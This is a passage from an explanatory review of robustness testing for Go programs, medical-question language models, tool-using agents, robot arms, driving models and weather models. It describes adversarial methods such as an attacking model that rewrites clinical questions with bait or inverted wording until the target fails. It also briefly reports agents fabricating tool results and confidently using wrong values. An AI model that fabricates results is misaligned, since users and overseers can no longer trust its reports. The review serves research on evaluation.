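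Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Until then, a defender's success against an old attacker shows only that it can resist that attacker. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes the same pattern with a simulated humanoid robot, where defences repaired particular failures and later attacks targeted those defences.

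### Altered medical questions

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) applied an adaptive search to questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They tested 16 language models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may do better. The median model scored 86 per cent on MedQA.

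The researchers first told the models that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median to 80 per cent. For each model, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and let an attacking program built on o3 alter them in six ways.

| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negated answer | "None of the options are correct" replaces the correct option | Changes |
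| Inverted question | Asks which drug is *not* the best choice | Changes |
| Impossible value | A body temperature of 48 °C, with a new option for reporting false information | Changes |
| More options | Eight or nine options instead of four or five | Stays the same |
| Distraction | An unrelated diagnosis in a relative or a pet | Stays the same |
| Bait | Three sentences that favour a wrong answer | Stays the same |

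In each round, the attacking program read the model's earlier answers and chose one or more changes. It had up to five rounds and stopped at the first wrong answer. On average, models went on to fail 94 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed 69 per cent.

If each round had an independent 43 per cent chance of making the model fail, five rounds would be enough to reach 94 per cent (1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.94), so these rates don't mean that a model gets 94 per cent of reworded questions wrong. The most effective single change, inverting the question, caused failures in 60 per cent of cases on average. That change also alters the right answer, so it tests whether the model notices that the question is different. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 14 per cent of those with extra options invalid, compared with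 3 or 4 per cent of those that were inverted or given impossible values.

A second experiment avoids the problem of repeated attempts. Pan and colleagues took 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and tested the six models that did best on them. The attacking program picked a criterion that the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the prompt once to try to make the model miss it. The attack succeeded in 76 per cent of cases on average. The model with the best original score, o3, was no more robust than the other five.

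The bias test comes closest to a perturbation in the strict sense, because it did not change the patient's medical condition. When the attacking program added one sentence to a clinical note, such as a statement that a senior doctor favoured some treatment, the models changed their recommendation in 81 per cent of cases. When it changed the patient's social identity, language or emotional tone, they did so in about 24 per cent. A changed recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake, since the notes deliberately gave little detail and some cases may have had more than one reasonable answer.

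### Realism and the permitted set

One objection to all such tests is that real opponents don't work this way. Someone who can adjust every pixel of a picture could often just substitute another picture. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to another attack on KataGo from about the same time, in which researchers added two moves to the board that barely changed the estimated chance of winning but made the program play badly. They argue that an attacker with that much control could simply make KataGo resign. Chang and colleagues found in their review that many robustness tests of medical models use questions no clinician would ask. A doctor might well mistype a temperature, but few patients ask which drug is not the best one.

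Testers also decide in advance which kinds of change the opponent may make. A network that resists every change of up to 8 per colour value may still fail if an opponent rotates the picture or makes a large change to a few pixels. Results also depend heavily on the distance measure used. *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap across different measures that averaged 23.5 percentage points over ten models. Pan and colleagues restricted their attacker to six kinds of change, and they acknowledge that developers could train on those six. An opponent's inputs can therefore be new to the model even when its developer already knows the kind of change involved.

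The Go results are a better answer to the first objection than to the second. Every move in the attack was legal, a person could repeat it, and testers probably would not have found the weakness in any realistic number of ordinary games. Testers can also measure how much a deliberate search for errors adds to random testing. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which tests chess-playing models, compares an opponent that picks legal moves to provoke an illegal reply with one that picks legal moves at random. If the first opponent causes many more errors, random testing has missed them.

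Users still can't predict from a worst-case score how often a system will fail, because that depends on who is trying to make it fail. KataGo's weakness hardly mattered while nobody knew about it. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other players used it to beat KataGo and several other leading Go programs.

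## Software agents under faults, changed tools and reworded instructions

An agent can run into trouble even when no one is working against it, such as when a booking service times out, an update renames a database field, or a customer phrases a request unusually. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents built on 15 language models cope with such conditions. They measured reliability separately from accuracy, using four properties that engineers look for in aircraft and nuclear plants. *Consistency* means behaving the same way each time, and *robustness* means holding up when conditions change. *Predictability* means that the agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail, and *safety* means that its failures do limited harm.

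### The tasks and the changes

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two existing sets of tasks. One of them, GAIA, consists of questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as finding a web page, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. They used 165 of these questions. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer, apart from formatting.

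In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks raised measured accuracy and improved calibration for many agents. An agent that solves a task correctly but is marked as failing because the answer key is wrong will look overconfident as well as inaccurate.

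Each agent attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then made three kinds of change:

- For *reworded instructions*, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- For *faults*, a program placed between the agent and its tools made calls go wrong with a probability of 0.2.
- For *changed formats*, the tools used different field names and layouts, so a departure at "14:00:00" might appear as "2:00 PM".

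All three are meant to be perturbations that leave the task unchanged, but a language model's rewording may alter it. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording of that question names Paris, which gives away the first step. The protocol discards very short rewordings but describes no human check that the rest keep the original meaning, so some may have made a task easier.

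### Scoring consistency and robustness

To score consistency of outcome, let p̂ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. The score over T tasks is

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a result that can only be success or failure. If p is the probability of success, that variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on it, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

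Two agents with 60 per cent accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that solves the same 60 per cent of tasks every time scores 1, while one with a 60 per cent chance of solving each task has a true score of 0.04. Users of the first agent can learn which jobs not to give it, but users of the second have to check all of its work.

Using five runs per task somewhat inflates an erratic agent's score. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds with probability p, its expected score on a task is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5, so an agent that succeeds half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0. An earlier preprint stated the calculation incorrectly, and figures quoted from it may differ from the current ones.

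Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy under the change / ordinary accuracy, 1).

If accuracy falls from 60 to 54 per cent under faults, robustness is the ratio of the second figure to the first, or 0.90. An agent that gets 10 per cent in both conditions scores 1, so the ratio means little unless the accuracy appears beside it. Because the ratio compares totals, an agent that fails six tasks it used to solve and solves six it used to fail also scores 1, even though its results changed on twelve tasks. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

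### Succeeding every time

The designers of τ-bench proposed a measure called *pass^k*, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, of which 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 56/120, or 47 per cent. Cubing 0.8 would give 51 per cent. That shortcut is too high on average, because 0.8 is itself an estimate and cubing it exaggerates the effect of lucky runs.

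Developers often instead report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the same example, pass@3 is 100 per cent because only two runs failed, so any three must include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but it is a poor guide for an airline issuing refunds, which can't make several attempts and keep only the correct one.

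The difference grows with the number of attempts. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If an agent always solves the same four-fifths of its tasks and always fails the rest, its average pass^k is 80 per cent for any k. Reliable failure raises the consistency score but not pass^k.

### Results for the 15 models

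Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because rare disasters could go unnoticed in a good average. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

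Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, so outcome consistency was low for every model. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the test. GAIA agents search the live web, where pages and search results can change between runs. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' *temperature* to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness from the text generation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so they ran with the provider's defaults. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, so this difference in settings could hide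 some progress in consistency.

Robustness results were better, with most models scoring close to 1 under injected faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, although the effect varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline request in τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead a model to start a different search, and later steps build on any mistake.

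The predictability test had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, but all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its successes from its failures. If it reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and gets 70 per cent of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' ratings still gave almost no information about which tasks had gone wrong. On GAIA,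 most models could partly separate successes from failures, but discrimination hasn't improved noticeably, and some of the most recent models do worse than earlier ones.

The study covers only two sets of tasks and uses a single *scaffold* (the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step) for each. Rabanser and colleagues note that other scaffolds could produce quite different results. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

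### How severe the faults were

The high scores under faults depend on which faults were tested. Nine in ten produced an obvious error, such as a timeout, a server error, a lost connection or a refusal because of too many requests. The others cut a reply short, garbled it or left it empty. No fault replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one.

Few of the faults may even have reached the agent. In the code outline published with the paper, the program that injects a fault then retries the call itself, up to three times. Those retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent receives an error only if all three fail. On that reading, the share of calls that return a fault to the agent is

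0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2 per cent. The paper's text describes the agent as doing the retrying, so the true share may be higher.

The fault rate makes a large difference to the robustness score. In a task with ten tool calls, a rate of 2.1 per cent per call gives a 19 per cent chance of at least one fault, while a rate of 20 per cent gives an 89 per cent chance. If a fault ruins half of the runs it affects, an agent with the same ability to recover would score about 0.90 at the lower rate and 0.55 at the higher one.

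Other researchers avoid this problem by controlling when faults occur. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) triggers one fault partway through each task and excludes trials in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies the probability of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 0.5, which can show where performance starts to break down.

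It also matters whether retrying would help. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) records this for each fault. For example, an agent can wait out a temporary limit on requests but not an account suspension. In the outline from Rabanser and colleagues, every call, including a retry, has the same small chance of failing, so retrying will nearly always work.

Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used mostly permanent faults and got a very different result. They injected faults into the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and tested two open models with three scaffolds. The average task completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40, far below the near-perfect scores of the 15 models. The models, tasks and scoring also differed, so the permanence of the faults can't explain the whole gap. Still, the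 phrase "robust to tool faults" is unclear unless it specifies the kind of fault.

### Faults without an error message

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested obvious and hidden faults on the same tasks. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it into euros, built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. The affected tool returns either an error message or a well-formed but wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock, and does so either on the first call only or for the whole task.

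A second version of the test warned the agent that tools might fail and described ways to recover. The table gives task completion rates for two of the nine models.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Error message, first call only | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
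| Wrong value, first call only | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong value, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Wrong values did much more damage than error messages, even when a second call would have returned the right value. The warning helped a lot, so part of the problem is that the agents didn't suspect their tools. But the warning might make an agent waste time checking good data. Sonnet's success without faults barely changed, but the paper is unclear on whether those runs included the warning.

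GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated ToolMaze's tasks and also took the top two places in its overall ranking. That may be a coincidence, but a model could do better on tasks that resemble what it would write.

Hidden faults also cause trouble with real tools. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records what an agent's tools return, then reruns the agent with one response altered, for example by replacing a current value with one that is a week old. Of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result rather than crashing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invented a result even when an error message was in the text they were working from.

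For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Go researchers) searched for especially harmful disturbances. They took categories of disturbance from records of real interactions with agents, including failed calls, missing data and contradictory users. A language model then wrote the disturbances, and the researchers refined its instructions so that the disturbances would lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable.

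Across 24 models, accuracy fell by 20.8 per cent on average. GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, fell from 81 per cent to 61 per cent with disturbed tools and to 72 per cent with disturbed users. The result with disturbed tools corresponds to a robustness of 0.75. The evaluation searched for harmful disturbances, as the attacks on Go programs did, so its results don't estimate ordinary failure rates.

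In *AgentNoiseBench*, failed calls hurt agents' performance more than wrong outputs did, the opposite of the ToolMaze result. The difference may come from how the faults were made. ToolMaze corrupts a value that the agent needs, while *AgentNoiseBench* requires each disturbance to leave enough information to solve the task, which probably limits how misleading an output can be.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults. Its benchmark of 1,106 tasks, ToolBench-X, includes outdated documentation, requests altered on the way to a tool, crashes, changed output formats and conflicting sources. People checked that every task could still be solved. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 per cent. It did best with changed formats (75.0 per cent) and worst with altered requests (35.3 per cent), where the agent has to work out that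 the tool received something other than what it sent. Tian and colleagues also compared ToolBench-X with ten other tool-use benchmarks. Nine included none of these five types of fault, and *AgentNoiseBench* included two.

### Measuring recovery

An agent can reach a correct final answer without recovering well, since it may have tried every tool at random or never encountered the fault. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate a recovery rate using only the runs in which a fault occurred. Retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another tool, and stopping when the task has become impossible all count as recovery.

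They also score wasted effort. If c* is the smallest number of calls needed to finish after the fault and c is the number the agent makes, the recovery cost of a successful run is

1 − c*/c.

An agent that makes eight calls when four would be enough receives a penalty of 0.5, and a failed run receives a penalty of 1. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) also assesses the quality of recovery, but with fixed limits on steps, calls and retries. Without such limits, an agent could get through many temporary faults just by repeating the same call, which might be expensive or overload a struggling service.

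*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) checks what the agent actually left behind in a real installation of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. The agent must read some files, create a report and an entry in the list of problems, then verify the result. Because the instructions supply the exact text, the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a procedure, not whether it can write a good report.

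In the main comparison, 318 of 1,879 runs with known outcomes ended with the correct files and entries but still failed. In nearly all of these, the agent skipped required reading or verification and didn't give its final answer in the required format.

Gupta also tested whether advice helps. When an agent tried to stop too early, it received either a neutral reminder or a message listing the unfinished steps and suggesting what to do. For GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, the advice lowered the rate of full success from 65.7 to 57.4 per cent. In 20 matched pairs of runs, the agent given the reminder succeeded and the agent given the advice failed. All 20 pairs involved limits on requests that lasted one or five seconds. The advised agents made no further calls and reported that the task was incomplete.

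The advice told them to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. This may have encouraged them to give up, although Gupta couldn't isolate the cause. In ToolMaze, by contrast, the warning improved every model's overall score. A company that adds recovery instructions to an agent therefore needs to test those particular instructions.

The table compares how these tests are built.

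| Test | Faults | Is recovery scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly error messages; some truncated, garbled or empty replies | No, only the ratio of accuracies |
| Iannillo and Owotogbe | Mostly permanent faults; some temporary or intermittent | Only through the task score |
| Zhu and colleagues | Error messages and wrong values, temporary or permanent | Yes, with a cost for wasted calls |
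| Mazumder and Lia | Twelve types, including timeouts, old values and tampered tool descriptions | Pass or fail on each scenario |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | Failed calls; missing, wrong, misleading or irrelevant output; confusing users | No, but each step must stay valid |
| Tian and colleagues | Outdated documentation, altered requests, crashes, changed formats, conflicting sources | Only through the final result |
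| Sigdel and Baral | Repeatable faults, including changed interfaces and refused permissions | Yes, within fixed limits |
| Gupta | Request limits, server errors, false confirmations, withdrawn permissions | Through the final state and required steps |

All of these tests use tasks and faults that the researchers chose in advance. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter, and they want benchmarks that generate new interfaces and fault patterns instead of reusing a fixed set.

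### Whether better models make separate tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that this would not be necessary for an agent that always succeeds, since it would be consistent by definition and could state complete confidence without ever being wrong. But current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

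For consistency, the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If average accuracy is a, the consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 60 per cent accuracy that minimum is 0.04, so the score could be almost anything. At 90 per cent it is 0.64, and at 99 per cent it is 0.96, which leaves little for a separate measure to add. Robustness has no such minimum, since an agent could complete 99 per cent of its tasks under ordinary conditions and none after an update to its tools.

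Evidence on whether larger models recover better is mixed. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in ordinary success but only 4.88 points in recovery. The models came from four developers and differed in much more than size. Iannillo and Owotogbe compared two models from one family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger model did not keep a greater share of its ordinary score under faults.

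Reasoning seems to help in some settings. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, while *AgentNoiseBench* concludes that reasoning ability and robustness aren't closely related. Its own figures vary, though, and with disturbed tools on τ²-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 78 per cent of its ordinary score when it reasoned first and 68 per cent when it didn't.

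In one of Gupta's later experiments, two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model, completed every recoverable case he observed, while GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs. But the tasks were familiar from earlier experiments, and the surrounding software handled some of the recovery automatically. That software can affect results as much as the model does. In another experiment, adding one automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's full successes under request limits from 21 to 46 out of 48.

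## Robots, vehicles and weather models outside their training conditions

Testers can physically measure many of the conditions that robot arms, cars and weather models handle, such as the position of a camera, the layout of a road or the air pressure at the centre of a storm. They can therefore keep part of the range out of training and state precisely what is missing. This is harder with text, where testers often can't say how far a new case is from the training data.

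### Robot arms on a table

LIBERO is a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, for example to put a can of soup in a basket. Some robot models now succeed in more than 95 per cent of attempts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) argues that such scores reveal little about performance in unfamiliar conditions, because the standard test scenes closely resemble the training data. Some high-scoring models still made the grasping movement after the researchers removed the object. They moved almost identically when meaningless text replaced the instruction, and when the object was in a new place, they reached for its original position. Memorised movements would explain this behaviour, but the paper cautions that these examples don't prove it.

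The researchers chose eight of the tasks for testing and altered them in two ways. They set up 22 *static shifts*, such as a different camera position, before the robot started and left them in place throughout. Another 20 *runtime interventions* happened while the robot was working, such as the target moving, an obstacle appearing or the camera failing. Both test whether the robot can work in an unfamiliar scene, and the interventions also test whether it changes a plan that no longer fits. Reviewers watched recordings of every altered task over six rounds and removed any tasks that were invalid or physically impossible.

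The table gives success rates, in per cent, for six of the 17 models.

| Robot model | Standard tasks | Static shifts | Runtime interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |

Across all 17 models, static shifts lowered success by 25 to 42 percentage points and runtime interventions by 17 to 33 points, with an average of 26.5. Rewording the instruction usually made little difference. This isn't clear evidence of a strength, because a model that ignores its instructions would also do well on this test.

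Results for changes made before a task started didn't predict results for changes made partway through, even when the physical change was similar. When the object's destination changed, LingBot-VA succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts if the change came before the start and 29 per cent if it came during the task. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6 per cent success for a change before the start and 61 per cent for one during the task. Wibowo and colleagues found that none of the reinforcement-learning studies they mapped had tested a change in what the agent observes, which would include camera changes.

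Some combinations of shifts reduced success far more than the individual shifts did. With one pair of static shifts, five models each succeeded in at least 69 per cent of attempts under either shift alone. If the two shifts had caused failures independently, success under both would have been between 63 and 87 per cent, but it was between 9 and 13 per cent. Because there are only eight test tasks, a rate near 12.5 per cent could mean that every model was still able to do the same one task and none of the others. The combination may therefore have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any model.

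The researchers chose all these changes, and they also released training demonstrations for the 32 tasks they didn't use for testing. When they trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, its average success rate on the test tasks rose from 48 to 70 per cent across five families of change. The rate rose from 20 to 96 per cent with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8 to 21 per cent with a changed camera.

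The score counts only completed tasks. A robot that stops safely in front of an obstacle and never finishes gets the same zero as one that crashes into it, and asking for help earns no credit. One experiment suggests that stopping can be useful. When the researchers paused the robot after a runtime intervention, success rose by 19 to 28 points for four of five models but fell by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. The pause may have let some disturbances pass. But the researchers imposed it, and a robot on its own would first have to detect that something had changed.

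### Elephants, walls and missing cones

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that self-driving cars had failed tests with elephants and painted walls. Prada (2026), in *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, traced the story to *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a preprint from the University of Tübingen. *Fail2Drive* tested seven research models in the driving simulator CARLA, not commercial cars. Companies' records from public roads are a separate kind of evidence.

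Most tests in the CARLA driving simulator reuse scenarios from the models' training. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead built 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has a standard scenario, and the other changes one thing but keeps the same road, traffic and destination, so any sizeable difference in performance is likely to come from that change. The 17 kinds of change include animals in place of pedestrians, oddly parked cars and a completely blocked road. The rules forbid training on them.

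The average success rate fell by 22.8 per cent. This is a relative change, which *BLUE* (2026), a later driving paper that uses the same test, writes as

100 × (result on changed routes − result on standard routes) / result on standard routes.

The average fall was about 15 percentage points. SimLingo, one of the better models, succeeded on 79 per cent of the standard routes and 55 per cent of the changed ones.

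Gerstenecker and colleagues then analysed the four models that did well on standard routes, using a score that combines success rate with driving quality. The score fell by 54 per cent on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, and by 34 per cent on those that required steering around an unfamiliar obstacle. It fell by only 7 per cent on routes where the car had to slow down or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance. The animals, including the elephants in the headlines, belong to this last, easier group. Two of the models were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, humanlike legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles.

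The hardest obstacle was a wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. All four models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. TransFuser++ didn't react to the wall even though it has a laser sensor that measures distance.

Better sensors wouldn't fix every failure. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it doesn't have to recognise objects in images. But when the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to zero. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane.

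Gerstenecker and colleagues checked that the routes were passable by extending a rule-based driving program to handle the new scenarios. The program succeeded on 95 per cent of the changed routes. However, it gets exact positions from the simulator, so its success doesn't prove that a car could complete the routes with cameras alone.

Unlike the robot test, this one gives credit for some safe stops. When trucks or hay bales block the whole road, the correct response is to stop and wait, but the models often kept following their lane. When there is a way past an obstacle, the car is supposed to take it. Models get no credit for warning a passenger or handing over control. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

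### Quality and stability in traffic prediction

Testers can also create a shift from recordings of real traffic by choosing which ones to leave out of training. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* with about 45,000 scenes from a dataset collected by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The models in the study only predict where vehicles and other road users will go next. A self-driving system needs these predictions to plan its own route.

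The researchers first gave every scene a value for some property, then withheld the scenes at one end of the range:

- *BackgroundAgents* withholds the 15 per cent of scenes with the most road users that have no effect on the car making the recording. The test then deletes those road users, which ideally shouldn't change the predictions for the car.
- *EgoSafeShift* withholds the 15 per cent with the highest scores for danger to the car.
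- *Environments* withholds groups of scenes with distinctive road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long, straight roads.

Navarro and colleagues measured robustness in two ways. *Quality* compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor, which sees only the car's past movement and neither the map nor other road users. *Stability* compares the model with a copy of itself trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. Both use the ratio

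ρ = reference error / model's error,

where a value above 1 means that the model did better than the reference. For each of five error measures, the score is √(ρ_seen × ρ_unseen), which combines results on scenes like those in training with results on the withheld scenes. The researchers average this over the five measures, then over the three tests.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
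| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor has the highest stability and by far the largest errors, so stability alone is a poor guide to which model to use. Small differences may also mean little, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test.

A stability score can also hide a loss. In EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's best guess at a vehicle's final position was off by 2.11 metres on familiar scenes and 2.36 metres on the withheld, more dangerous ones. On the random split, the two figures were 2.31 and 2.33 metres. Its stability on this measure is therefore

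√(2.31/2.11 × 2.33/2.36) ≈ 1.04,

which suggests a slight improvement, although its error was 11 per cent higher on the withheld scenes. Removing the dangerous scenes from training had also removed them from the familiar test set, and the easier set offset the loss on the harder one.

Wayformer's stability across all five measures was 1.03 in this test. But the share of scenes in which one of its predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path rose from 5.2 to 6.6 per cent. On the withheld scenes, the naive predictor's rate was lower, at 5.3 per cent, and AutoBot, the least stable model in the table, had the lowest, at 3.2 per cent. Someone concerned mainly with collisions would therefore choose a different model from someone relying on either overall score.

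The tester uses a published rule to choose in advance which real traffic scenes to withhold. One of the five measures accounts for the model's confidence in its best guess. None rewards a model for signalling that a scene is unfamiliar, and the test can't include a safe stop because the model isn't driving a vehicle.

### Cyclones withheld from a weather model

Weather models can be tested more cleanly than robots or vehicles. Their usual training data are public, so researchers can remove a type of event, retrain the model from scratch and test it on the events they removed. Those events are real and were recorded by instruments, so researchers don't have to judge whether a test case is realistic or what the correct answer was. Forecasts also don't affect the weather, so every model can be tested on the same storm.

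Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather six hours at a time. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. To imitate one, the researchers removed from its training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three levels of a five-level scale. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

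This removed a quarter of the training data, which alone might have weakened the model. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained every version five times from different starting points, which showed how much results varied between runs.

The control did about as well on the 20 storms as the version trained on all the data. Both tended to underestimate the storms' strength but forecast their development fairly well. The version never trained on strong storms did not forecast their development well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in one day, it predicted that the storm would first weaken and then slowly recover to a moderate Category 3. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, the model predicted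 that the storm would weaken.

Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. Sun and colleagues call such false negatives the worst type of error for decisions like evacuation. The usual scores didn't reveal the problem either, because all three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The model's training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these get their energy in a different way and didn't help it forecast strong cyclones. It did learn from strong cyclones in another ocean. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model still forecast that new storms there would intensify, often to Category 5, although usually less accurately than the version trained on all the data. Checking one measurement in one place therefore isn't enough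 to establish that an event is new to a model.

The experiment is limited to one older model and one kind of extreme, and Sun and colleagues can only speculate that the result applies to others. The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ERA5 shows the strongest cyclones as weaker than they were, so the researchers set their own pressure limit for Category 5 within those data.

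### Record-breaking weather

Retraining a weather model many times takes a lot of computing, so other researchers test models on new conditions that occur naturally. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. They set this rule in advance and did not pick individual events. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, but these aren't independent, because one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

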